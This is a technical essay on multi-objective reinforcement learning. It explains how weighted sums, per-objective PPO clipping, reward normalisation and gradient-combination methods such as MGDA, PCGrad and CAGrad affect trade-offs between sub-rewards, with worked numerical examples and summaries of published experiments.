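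Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the achievable returns in finite tasks form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. Nearly every weight vector selects a corner, and the mixtures along an edge are optimal only when the weight vector is exactly perpendicular to it. The point (8.5, 3.5), halfway between two of the corners above, is optimal only when the first weight is exactly 0.7. Every other point on the edge is then equally good, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

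A large jump in behaviour can mean only a small loss for the person. If their true first weight is 0.69 and the fit gives 0.71, training moves the policy towards (10, 0), which scores just 0.1 below the best policy under their true weights. But the behaviour is completely different, and each new fit may switch it back. Errors in the estimated returns can also switch the behaviour, because at a weight of 0.69 the two corners' scores differ by only 0.1, and slightly overestimating the lower one can reverse their order. Lu and colleagues point out that a single network trained for all weights has to learn a function with jumps, which is hard to fit.

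Their remedy adds a strongly concave function $f$ of the policy's action probabilities to every sub-reward:

$$\tilde r_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\alpha f\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Since the weights sum to one, the weighted reward gains a single $\alpha f$ term. A strongly concave function has at least a minimum downward curvature everywhere, so it favours mixtures over extremes and rounds off the corners. Lu and colleagues prove that each positive weight vector then has a unique optimal return vector, which varies continuously with the weights. They use entropy for $f$, so for fixed weights the problem becomes the one that SAC solves.

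If the three corners are actions in a one-step task and $\alpha=1$, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted score. Its average returns are about (8.3, 3.7) at a first weight of 0.69 and about (8.5, 3.4) at 0.71, so the jump is gone. This introduces a small bias, because the policy still takes the (0, 10) action about 1% of the time, which puts its returns slightly inside the front. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but makes the policy respond more sharply to the weights. Tchebycheff scalarisation with $z=(10,10)$ also removes the jump, with returns moving from (7.8, 5.1) to (7.9, 4.9), and its solutions stay on the front.

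Lu and colleagues tested their algorithm, CAPQL, on four simulated robots, with weights within 22.5 degrees of the equal-weight direction. Averaged over five runs, it beat two earlier weighted-sum methods and a continuous-action version of one of them. The last comparison is the most informative, because the two earlier methods had to split each action dimension into a few fixed values. CAPQL's results also varied much less between runs than those of the continuous version. On the one-legged Hopper robot, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.02 made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance fell. This fits the theory, but entropy also makes the policy explore more, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of a smoother target. In a small planning task, Kubo and colleagues found that CAPQL reached points between the corners but covered the front unevenly,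 as expected from the bias.

### Opposing advantages inside PPO

A weighted sum can also cause problems when the weights are fixed. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) argue that PPO loses useful information when it combines the advantages before clipping. For example, if an action has an advantage of +3 on one objective and −2 on another, equal weights turn these into +1.5 and −1, which sum to only +0.5. The magnitudes of the weighted advantages add up to 2.5, so 80% of the total magnitude cancels out.

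In one study, cancellation removed 50 to 65% of the advantage magnitude during training. The gradients of two objectives conflicted in roughly 30 to 55% of training steps, and conflicts became more common as the policy approached the Pareto front.

D3PO estimates and normalises an advantage for each objective, applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately, and only then combines the results in a weighted sum. It trains one policy that takes the weight vector as an input, so a user can change the trade-off after training. A second component discourages the policy from behaving identically under different weights. It measures the divergence between the policy's action probabilities under two nearby weight vectors, and penalises the squared difference between that divergence and a target proportional to the distance between the vectors.

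Ambadkar and colleagues compared D3PO with earlier methods, including CAPQL, on standard simulated tasks. Every method interacted with the environment for 5 million steps on the continuous robot tasks and 2 million on those with discrete actions. Each result is the average of five runs. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Objectives | D3PO hypervolume | Best earlier method |
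|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| Ant | 2 | 2.88 | 1.17 |
| Ant | 3 | 3.65 | 1.08 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 4.03 | 2.08 |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.77 | 6.38 |
| Minecart | 3 | 5.35 | 5.05 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 1.23 | 1.06 |

D3PO has the largest hypervolume in every row, by a wide margin on Ant and Humanoid. Its 22% gain on the nine-objective task amounts to only about 2% per objective, because hypervolume multiplies the improvements across objectives. Expected utility on that task rose by a similar percentage, from 3.44 to 3.50.

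The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Ambadkar and colleagues reran them on newer versions of the environments and gave every method two hidden layers of 64 units. Lu and colleagues had used layers of 256 units for CAPQL.

The ablations are more useful for finding the cause because they change one part of the same algorithm at a time. They used 1.5 million steps on tasks with two objectives each. The table gives hypervolume in units of 100,000.

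| Task | Weight, then clip | Normalise each, weight, then clip | Clip each, then weight (full D3PO) | D3PO without the diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.22 |

Ambadkar and colleagues describe separate clipping as the main source of the gain and normalisation as secondary, which holds on Ant but not on Humanoid, where normalising each objective added 1.17 and separate clipping added 1.09. On Hopper, separate clipping beat early weighting by 0.07, more than twice the spread between runs of either version, but the middle version's results varied too much to rank it. On Humanoid, removing the diversity term left a front with a single point, even with separate clipping.

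These results mostly concern how many trade-offs one policy can cover. POPR trains for a single weight vector between fits of its weights, and the results provide less evidence about whether such training is unstable.

### When a small advantage is the right signal

Cancellation is less of a problem than the figures suggest. If the goal is to maximise the weighted return, an action that helps one objective and hurts another nearly as much is only slightly better than average, so a small combined advantage is the correct signal. It also doesn't necessarily make the update small, because standard PPO implementations rescale each batch's advantages to unit variance, as Munn and colleagues note.

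Some cancellation would occur even if the objectives were unrelated. Adding $d$ independent, normally distributed advantages with equal weighted spreads cancels a fraction $1-1/\sqrt d$ of their magnitude on average, which is 29% for two objectives, 42% for three and 67% for nine. Two unrelated noisy gradients have a negative inner product about half the time, so conflict in 30 to 55% of steps is weak evidence that the objectives systematically oppose each other.

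The rise in conflict late in training is expected if training is succeeding, because the weighted gradients sum to zero by definition at a Pareto-stationary point. With two objectives, the gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, unless at least one is zero.

The stronger part of the argument concerns clipping. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that, given the same advantages, weighting the objectives before clipping rather than after it can change the gradient only if the probability ratio is outside the clipping range and the objectives' advantages for the action differ in sign.

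Take equal weights, advantages of 2 and −1.8, a ratio of 1.3 and $\epsilon=0.2$. The combined advantage is $0.5\times2-0.5\times1.8=0.1$. As in the earlier door example, ordinary PPO clips the sample, while separate clipping keeps the gradient of the objective that the action hurts:

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{early}}=0,\qquad \nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{late}}=0.5\times(-1.8)\,\nabla_\theta\rho=-0.9\,\nabla_\theta\rho.$$

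The late version lowers the probability of an action that is slightly better than average under the chosen weights, because the ratio $\rho$ has already passed its upper limit and the update pulls it back. Between 0.8 and 1.2, both versions have a slope of +0.1 in $\rho$, so they slightly raise the action's probability. Above 1.2, the early version is flat, while the late version has a slope of −0.9. Below 0.8, the early version has a slope of +0.1 and the late version has a slope of +1. Separate clipping therefore pushes the ratio strongly back towards the allowed range from either side.

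D3PO's gains may instead come from keeping the policy closer to the one that collected the data, rather than from preserving information about the trade-off. Xie and colleagues criticised PPO because a clipped sample can't bring its own ratio back into range. Clipping each objective separately partly fixes this, most strongly for actions on which the objectives disagree. An experiment could test this explanation by weighting the objectives early and adding an explicit penalty for ratios outside the range. If that matched late weighting, the preserved signal would not be the reason for the gains.

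Evidence from other systems is mixed. Munn and colleagues' results showed that separate clipping alone can lower returns on harder tasks. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) combines the objectives before clipping and still gets a wide range of behaviour from one policy for a four-legged robot. Its three objectives are following commands, stability and energy efficiency, while terms such as posture and foot contact stay in a fixed part of the reward that the user can't adjust. Of 100 weight settings tested in simulation, 67 produced behaviour that none of the others dominated. On a real robot, changing only the weights cut energy use by up to 30.4% relative to the balanced setting. Combining objectives before clipping therefore doesn't have to end in collapse, although a third of the settings were still dominated.

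Ambadkar and colleagues also tried non-linear ways of combining objectives inside PPO, without success. In one attempt, they replaced the weighted sum of clipped objectives with a log-sum-exp, the kind of smooth maximum used in smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. It behaved like a weighted sum with strong smoothing and became unstable with weak smoothing, because the effective weights then changed from one small batch to the next. This isn't a fair test of Tchebycheff scalarisation, because PPO's clipped objective measures the estimated improvement over the previous policy, whereas the Tchebycheff formula needs the shortfall of the total return. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a policy-gradient method that keeps a separate normalised advantage for each objective and resolves conflicts between the gradients afterwards.

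### Unequal reward scales

Li and colleagues warn that a large reward can dominate the total even when its weight is small. Each reward's influence on the policy gradient depends on how much its weighted advantage varies from one action to another. Suppose the progress advantage has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.9, while the energy advantage has a standard deviation of 20 and a weight of 0.1. Their weighted standard deviations are 0.9 and 2. If the two are uncorrelated, energy accounts for 83% of the variance of the combined advantage.

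Rescaling the combined advantage doesn't help, because it shrinks both parts equally. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) identifies this problem in training image generators on several rewards and normalises each reward separately before adding them. In the example above, this reverses the balance, so progress accounts for 99% of the variance.

*Two is better than one* (2026) measures the effect when training language models on two rewards that need no human labels. One reward measures agreement between a model's answers and lies between 0 and 1. The other measures the model's confidence and has a different scale. When the rewards were combined before normalisation, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately avoided this. The problem can be mistaken for a conflict between objectives when one of them has too little influence.

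Normalisation also changes the objective, because dividing advantage $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is equivalent to replacing its weight $\omega_i$ with $\omega_i/\sigma_i$. If the weights were fitted to comparisons between clips with the sub-rewards in their original units, this discards part of the preference the person expressed. In the example, energy would have almost no effect on the update, even if the person cares that much about each unit of it. This is another reason not to change the relative scales after fitting the weights.

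Munn and colleagues subtract the average from each objective's advantage, then divide all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum. The combined advantage then has unit variance, which keeps the size of the updates steady. The ratios between objectives don't change, so the normalisation doesn't silently alter the trade-off, but it also can't help a sub-reward whose scale was far too small to begin with.

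Standard deviations can also be a poor measure of scale. Suppose eight responses to a prompt score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 100. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 33, reduces the difference between 0 and 1 to 0.03, so the outlier dominates the scaled scores. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the method as fragile for pass-or-fail, tied and skewed rewards. Its alternative relies largely on the order of the scores, but keeps some information about the gaps between them and compresses extreme values.

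Rescaling objectives by positive numbers cannot remove a conflict between their gradients. It changes each gradient's length but not its direction, so the inner product of two conflicting gradients stays negative. Rescaling only affects which one dominates their sum.

### When the reward itself changes

The reward functions stay fixed during training in all these experiments. Preference-based learning adds another source of instability, because new comparisons change the reward while the policy is learning from it.

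Some of the apparent instability is only in the measurement. Suppose a policy has returns of (9, 4) and a new fit changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7). Its weighted return falls from 6.5 to 5.5, although its behaviour is the same. On a learning curve that shows only the total, this drop would look like a training failure. Plotting each sub-return separately avoids the confusion.

Changing the weights can also disrupt learning. PPO calculates advantages using a value estimate, which predicts future return. If a network predicts only the weighted total, its predictions are wrong as soon as the weights change. If it predicts each sub-return separately, the predictions remain valid for the current policy, and only their weights in the sum change. Fixed, separate sub-rewards have this benefit whether or not their gradients conflict. A single neural reward lacks it because retraining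 can change the reward for any state and action. Algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as SAC, must then recalculate the old rewards or learn from outdated ones.

A simple check is to freeze the reward partway through a run and continue training. If the swings stop, the refits probably caused them; if they persist, noisy estimates, clipping or unequal scales are more likely causes. Refits can also expose the sensitivity to weights. With the three corners above, if the fitted weight varies between 0.69 and 0.71, the target keeps switching between (7, 7) and (10, 0), even if the person's preferences never change. Averaging the weights over several fits would reduce the switching, but it can't remove the jump at 0.7.

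## Updates that improve every sub-reward at once

A step along the gradient of a weighted sum can lower one sub-reward even when another direction would raise them all. Several algorithms find such a direction from the separate gradients, written $g_i=\nabla_\theta J_i$ below.

### The shortest mixture of gradients

The best-known method is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri (2012) introduced in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*. It considers every mixture of the gradients with non-negative weights summing to one. These mixtures form the convex hull of the gradients, which for two gradients is the line segment between their tips. MGDA moves along the shortest vector in the hull:

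$$d=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2.$$

To see why this raises every return, take any $g_i$ and move from $d$ a fraction $t$ of the way towards it. The new vector is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than $d$:

$$\|d\|^2\le\|d+t(g_i-d)\|^2=\|d\|^2+2t\langle d,g_i-d\rangle+t^2\|g_i-d\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\|d\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\langle d,g_i\rangle\ge\|d\|^2$. A nonzero $d$ therefore has a positive inner product with every gradient. If $d$ is zero, the weights $\alpha$ satisfy the equation for a Pareto-stationary point. Conversely, the hull contains zero at every Pareto-stationary point, so its shortest vector is zero. MGDA therefore stops exactly at the Pareto-stationary points.

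Suppose the gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-3,1)$. Their sum is $(-2,1)$, which has inner products of −2 and 7 with them, so a small step along it lowers the first return. For two gradients, the weights have a closed form, which Hu and Luo (2024) give in *PA2D-MORL*:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\langle g_2-g_1,\,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},\ \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}.$$

Here $\alpha_1=13/17$ and $\alpha_2=4/17$, so $d=(1/17,\ 4/17)$, or about $(0.059,\ 0.235)$. Its inner product with each gradient is $1/17$, so both returns rise by the same amount.

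Equal gains are common but not guaranteed. The average of the inner products, weighted by $\alpha$, is $\|d\|^2$, and none of them is smaller, so every objective with a positive weight gains exactly $\|d\|^2$. An objective with zero weight can gain more. For example, with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, the shortest vector is $(1,0)$, and the returns rise by 1 and 3.

Among directions of the same length, MGDA's also gives the largest first-order gain to whichever objective gains least. Searching for this direction directly would mean optimising over millions of network parameters, but searching for $\alpha$ involves one number per objective and needs only the inner products between gradients. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, used this to apply MGDA to deep networks and derived an upper bound on the MGDA objective that takes one backward pass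 to compute, rather than one per task.

The resulting update can be very short. In the example, it is about a ninth as long as the sum of the gradients and less than a quarter as long as their average. A larger step size can compensate, but it also amplifies the noise. If both gradient estimates have independent noise of the same size and the weights stay fixed, the MGDA mixture has about 13% more noise than the average and less than a quarter of the signal.

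The result also depends on the sub-rewards' units. Multiplying the second sub-reward by 10 changes its gradient to $(-30,10)$ and the MGDA direction to about $(0.094,\ 0.292)$. The first return then rises by 0.094 and the second by only 0.0094 in its original units. MGDA equalises the weighted gains, so multiplying the second sub-reward's gradient by a larger weight to prioritise it makes its return rise less relative to the first.

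Implementations often rescale the gradients first. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sener and Koltun's code rescales them using each gradient's length and the current loss. MGDA still converges to a Pareto-stationary point after rescaling, though possibly a different one.

### Projecting away the conflict

PCGrad, the projection method of Yu and colleagues, changes the gradients only when they conflict. If $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle<0$, it removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

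$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$

It goes through the other objectives in random order, does the same for every $g_i$, and adds the results. In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(1,0)+0.3\times(-3,1)=(0.1,\ 0.3)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(-3,1)+3\times(1,0)=(0,\ 1)$. The update is $(0.1,\ 1.3)$, which raises the first return by 0.1 and the second by 1.

The same update can be written as $4g_1+1.3g_2$, so PCGrad is still a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that change at every step. For two conflicting gradients at an angle $\phi$, the gain on objective $i$ is $\|g_i\|^2\sin^2\phi$. Both returns rise unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the objective with the longer gradient gains more.

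With three or more objectives, PCGrad can lower a return even when a common ascent direction exists. After the algorithm projects the gradient $g_1$ away from $g_2$, projecting it away from $g_3$ can make it conflict with $g_2$ again. If $g_2$ is very short, its own contribution to the update may be too small to offset this conflict.

Yu and colleagues show that projection can beat the plain sum over a single step when the gradients conflict strongly and differ greatly in length, the summed objective curves sharply, and the step is large. A linear estimate then overestimates the gain on the dominant objective and underestimates the harm to the other. They also prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad converges either to the optimum of the sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed.

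When two sub-reward gradients are exactly opposed, the total can still improve. With gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, both MGDA and PCGrad give an update of zero, but a step to the left would raise the second return by three times as much as it lowered the first. Yu and colleagues argue that sampled gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed, so PCGrad should rarely stop at such a point.

### A bounded correction

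The third method keeps the original objective in view. CAGrad, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, starts with the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the direction that is best for the worst-off objective:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant $c$ limits the size of the correction. As with MGDA, the algorithm only has to search over one weight per objective. It finds the mixture $g_w=\sum_i w_ig_i$, with non-negative weights summing to one, that minimises $\langle g_w,g_0\rangle+c\|g_0\|\|g_w\|$, and then uses

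$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}.$$

With $c=0$ this is the average gradient, and as $c$ grows without limit the direction approaches MGDA's.

In the example, $g_0=(-1,\ 0.5)$. With $c=0.5$, CAGrad gives about $(-0.44,\ 0.5)$, which still lowers the first return. The first return stops falling when $c$ reaches about 0.9. The table shows the first-order change in each return per unit of step size.

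| Method | Update | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (−2, 1) | −2 | 7 |
| Average | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 3.5 |
| MGDA | (0.059, 0.235) | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| PCGrad | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.1 | 1 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (−0.44, 0.5) | −0.44 | 1.82 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.9$ | (0.006, 0.5) | 0.006 | 0.48 |

### Which methods respect the person's weights

Of the three, CAGrad is the only one that can guarantee progress on a chosen weighted sum. Replacing the average with $g_0=\sum_i\omega_ig_i$ makes it follow the weights fitted to a person's comparisons. Liu, Liu and colleagues allow for other main objectives but leave testing them to future work. The guarantee carries over directly. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough for the curvature of $J_\omega$, then

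$$J_\omega(\theta+\eta d)\ \ge\ J_\omega(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2}\big(\|g_0\|^2-\|d-g_0\|^2\big)\ \ge\ J_\omega(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2}(1-c^2)\|g_0\|^2.$$

For any $c$ below 1, every CAGrad step with exact gradients raises the weighted return until $g_0$ is zero. Progress can be slower at higher $c$, since the guaranteed gain at $c=0.9$ is only 19% of the gain at $c=0$. CAGrad also keeps moving at a Pareto-stationary point if another trade-off gives a higher weighted return. This lowers some sub-reward, as any algorithm must to reach the weighted optimum from such a point.

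MGDA does not use such weights, and its endpoint depends on where training starts. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran MGDA and PCGrad from five starting points on a two-parameter problem. Both methods reached the Pareto set every time, but at different points. In another test, a network learned to classify images from 500 labelled examples, with two auxiliary objectives meant to help. Adding MGDA cut the accuracy from 67% to 49%, because it largely neglected the main task.

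PCGrad lies between the two. Giving it the weighted gradients $\omega_ig_i$ changes the sum it optimises, but it can still stop where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

### Estimating the gradients from behaviour

One batch of recorded behaviour can provide the gradients for all the sub-rewards. Each estimate $\hat g_i$ is the usual policy gradient, calculated with the advantages for sub-reward $i$ alone. Those advantages come from a separate value estimate, or critic, for each sub-reward. Yu and colleagues apply PCGrad to the critic's gradients as well as the policy's when training one network on several tasks.

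These estimates are noisy, and solving for the weights from noisy estimates biases the update. Suppose $g_1=(1,0)$ is known exactly, but the estimate of $g_2$ is $(-1,1)$ half the time and $(-5,1)$ the other half, so its average is the true gradient, $(-3,1)$. MGDA's update is $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ in the first case and about $(0.027,\ 0.162)$ in the second, which averages to about $(0.114,\ 0.281)$. The inner product of this average with the true $g_2$ is about −0.06, so the updates lower the second return on average, even though each would raise both returns if its gradient estimates were exact.

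With fixed weights of 13/17 and 4/17, the same noise would average out exactly. The bias arises because the weights depend on the same random errors as the gradients they multiply. Larger batches reduce it. Changing the weights slowly also helps, since they then depend less on the current batch.

### What MOAC guarantees

MOAC, a multi-objective actor-critic algorithm, uses slowly changing weights. Zhou, Hairi and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have it repeat four steps:

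1. Update one critic per objective on a shared batch of experience.
2. Collect a new batch and use the critics to estimate each policy gradient.
3. Solve the MGDA problem on these estimates to get weights $\hat\lambda_t$.
4. Blend them with the previous weights, $\lambda_t=(1-\mu_t)\lambda_{t-1}+\mu_t\hat\lambda_t$, and move the policy along $\sum_i\lambda_{t,i}\hat g_i$.

Their guarantee concerns $d(\theta)$, the shortest mixture of the true gradients. After $T$ rounds, for a policy $\theta_{\hat T}$ picked at random from those rounds,

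$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d(\theta_{\hat T})\|^2\ \le\ \frac{C}{T}\Big(1+2\sum_{t=1}^T\mu_t\Big)+\frac{12}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T e_t+\frac{C'}{B}+12\,\zeta.$$

Here $e_t$ is the largest expected squared error in any critic's parameters, $B$ is the batch size, and $C$ and $C'$ are constants. The last term, $\zeta$, measures how badly even the best available critic fits the true values, and more data doesn't reduce it.

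The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded non-negative rewards, and a policy whose behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern from any starting state. It also requires that the returns' gradients not change too abruptly and that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ be bounded. The critics must be linear in fixed features that meet some technical conditions, which rules out the usual neural-network critics. Apart from the error due to $\zeta$, reaching $\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2\le\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon)$ samples, regardless of the number of objectives. This matches the best rate that Zhou and colleagues cite for a single objective.

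The choice of $\mu_t$ affects how fast the first term of the bound shrinks. If $\mu_t$ is always 1, MOAC uses each new MGDA solution in full, and the term never shrinks. With $\mu_t=1/t$ it shrinks like $\log T/T$, and with $\mu_t=1/t^2$ like $1/T$.

But the faster schedule, $\mu_t=1/t^2$, leaves MOAC close to a fixed weighted sum. The solution from round $s$ has a share of $1/(s(s+1))$ in the long-run weights, so the first batch alone accounts for half of them and the first ten for 91%. With $\mu_t=1/t$, the weights are the plain average of every solution so far. The theorem does not show that each update raises every return under either schedule. Zhou and colleagues note that fixed weights, with $\mu_t=0$ throughout, also achieve the $1/T$ rate.

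In the MOAC paper's test on video-recommendation logs with seven objectives, the method did better on six than a version that kept the weights from its first batch. Weights from a single batch are an easy baseline to beat, though, and the results have no error bars.

In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that MOAC finds an arbitrary Pareto-stationary policy. Their version, MOCHA, adds a Tchebycheff term so that a user can steer it with a weight vector $p$. The bound now contains $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. To cancel this factor, they set $\mu_t=p_{\min}^2/t^2$, but then the mixing weights hardly change. With $p_{\min}=0.05$, these weights keep more than 99% of their starting value no matter how long training runs.

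### Choosing training weights with the common direction

Hu and Luo's PA2D-MORL uses MGDA to train each policy in a population. It computes the policy's MGDA weights, which define its "Pareto ascent direction", and then runs PPO for several iterations on the sub-rewards combined with those weights. This direction raises every return at the start, but the weights stay fixed while the policy changes, so later iterations may not raise every return.

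The rest of the algorithm spreads the policies along the front. It divides the space of returns into sectors and randomly picks a policy to update from the best few in each. A third of the way through training, it also starts looking for large gaps between neighbouring undominated policies and trains the two policies on either side of each gap towards each other.

Hu and Luo tested this method on seven simulated robot tasks, with six runs each. It had the largest average hypervolume on all seven. Its lead over PGMORL, an earlier method that predicts which weights will help most, was only 5.787 to 5.782 on HalfCheetah, but 5.74 to 4.85 on Walker2d.

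It isn't clear how much of this comes from the Pareto ascent direction. Without the gap-filling step, the method beat PGMORL on only three of the seven tasks, and on Humanoid its hypervolume fell from 51.2 to 42.9. Hu and Luo did not test a version that changed only how the weights were chosen.

### Limiting each objective's influence

The methods so far combine gradients, whose lengths depend on the units of the rewards. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead limits how far each objective may move the policy. Its algorithm, MO-MPO, measures this movement by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

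For each objective $i$, a critic $Q_i(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. MO-MPO then finds the action probabilities $q_i$ that do best on that objective alone while staying within an average divergence $\epsilon_i$ of the old policy:

$$q_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_i(s,a)/\tau_i\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon_i$ determines the temperature $\tau_i$. Multiplying a reward by 20 multiplies both $Q_i$ and $\tau_i$ by 20, so $q_i$ stays the same. Finally, the algorithm fits one new policy to all the $q_i$, with another limit on the total change.

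Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and each objective favours a different one. With both KL limits at 0.01, the first objective raises the first action's probability to 0.57 and the second lowers it to 0.43. The policy that best fits both is their average, so the policy doesn't change. If the second limit drops to 0.002, the second objective can only lower the probability to 0.47, and the policy moves to about 0.52. The first objective's return then rises and the second's falls, so KL limits encode a preference between objectives but don't ensure that every return rises.

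Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on a one-step task with three actions. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, a weighted-sum version chose the best action for that reward even when its weight was 0.1 and the other's was 0.9, while MO-MPO's choices stayed the same. On a simulated humanoid, MO-MPO could still learn to run well when the energy penalty was ten times larger, but the weighted-sum version could not.

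MO-MPO has to meet each divergence limit accurately, which is difficult with ordinary policy-gradient updates. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2021) introduces a later algorithm, DiME, which moves the trade-off into the fitting step, where it minimises a weighted sum of the divergences between each $q_i$ and the new policy. DiME works with any method of improving the policy on a single objective, and its weights are easier to interpret than divergence limits.

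Both methods ignore the rewards' units, as normalising each reward separately does, so neither $\epsilon_i$ nor DiME's weights can simply replace weights fitted to human comparisons. Scale invariance is more useful when a person sets the priorities by hand and doesn't know how large the rewards will be.

### Where a common direction runs out

MGDA stops at any Pareto-stationary point, even a very poor one. For example, it stops at the untrained arm because the bonus for a fully open door has a zero gradient there. PCGrad doesn't treat a zero gradient as a conflict, so it keeps updating the policy. When gradients are estimated from samples, the estimate for the bonus may be tiny rather than zero, and MGDA will then give most of the weight to an estimate that is mainly noise.

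The same thing happens when a sub-reward reaches its maximum, because its gradient is zero there too. MGDA can then stop at a weakly Pareto-optimal policy, which can still improve on some objectives without worsening the others. Ta (2024) finds that this is common when several agents learn together, each with its own reward, and proposes a modified version, MGDA++. It provably reaches Pareto-optimal solutions for two smooth, convex objectives, but objectives generally don't meet these conditions when the policy is a neural network.

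Adding objectives makes it harder to find a direction that improves them all. A new gradient can enlarge the convex hull but never shrink it, so the hull's shortest vector gets shorter or stays the same. Suppose all the gradients have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.1. MGDA's gain per objective is then $(1-0.1(m-1))/m$ for $m$ objectives, which is 0.45 for two objectives, 0.27 for three and 0.02 for nine. With eleven, the gradients sum to zero and no direction improves every objective, even though each pair conflicts only mildly.

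Even a good Pareto-stationary policy may make the wrong trade-off between sub-rewards. Suppose the arm has settled on yanking the door, but the person would prefer a steady pull. No small change to the policy improves every sub-reward to first order, so the arm has to give up some progress to move more smoothly and use less energy, which means moving along the Pareto front.

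## Moving along the Pareto front

On the Pareto front, the gradients cancel under the balancing weights $\alpha_i$. The first-order changes in the returns along any direction $d$, weighted in the same way, therefore add up to zero:

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\langle g_i,d\rangle=\Big\langle\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\ d\Big\rangle=0.$$

If all the weights are positive and one return rises to first order, another must fall. With two sub-rewards, the weights also determine the ratio between the gain and the loss. At $\alpha=(0.8,\ 0.2)$, any policy change that lowers the first return raises the second by four times as much, to first order.

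The argument fails if a weight is zero. A policy trained to its optimum on progress alone has a progress gradient of zero, so progress gets all the weight. A small step towards smoothness then reduces progress by only a second-order amount.

With two sub-rewards and positive weights, every direction offers the same exchange rate to first order, so the choice between directions depends on curvature.

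### The tangent equation

Suppose $\theta$ maximises the weighted return for the weights $\alpha$. Change the weights to $\alpha+t\beta$, where the entries of $\beta$ sum to zero, and let the parameters follow the optimum as $t$ grows from zero, with initial velocity $v$. The weighted gradients must keep cancelling along the way. Differentiating that condition at $t=0$ gives

$$\sum_i\beta_i g_i+\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla^2J_i(\theta)\,v=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Hv=\sum_i\beta_i g_i\quad\text{with}\quad H=-\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla^2J_i(\theta).$$

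The Hessian $\nabla^2J_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of return $i$, so $H$ measures how sharply the weighted return curves downwards in each direction. *Tracing locally Pareto optimal points by numerical integration* (2020) derives this equation for two objectives. If the second-order conditions for an optimum hold strictly, $H$ is invertible and the equation becomes an ordinary differential equation whose solution traces the front.

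The tangent step is also a Newton step. At the old parameters, the gradient of the newly weighted return is $t\sum_i\beta_i g_i$, because the $\alpha$-weighted gradients sum to zero. Newton's method multiplies this by the inverse curvature, giving $tH^{-1}\sum_i\beta_i g_i=tv$ to first order in $t$. Moving along the tangent therefore starts optimising for the new weights. If a person's weights are $\omega$, setting $\beta=\omega-\alpha$ gives $v=H^{-1}\sum_i\omega_i g_i$, the ordinary weighted gradient corrected for curvature. POPR adds a tangent to that same gradient, so the tangent provides no further information about what the person wants.

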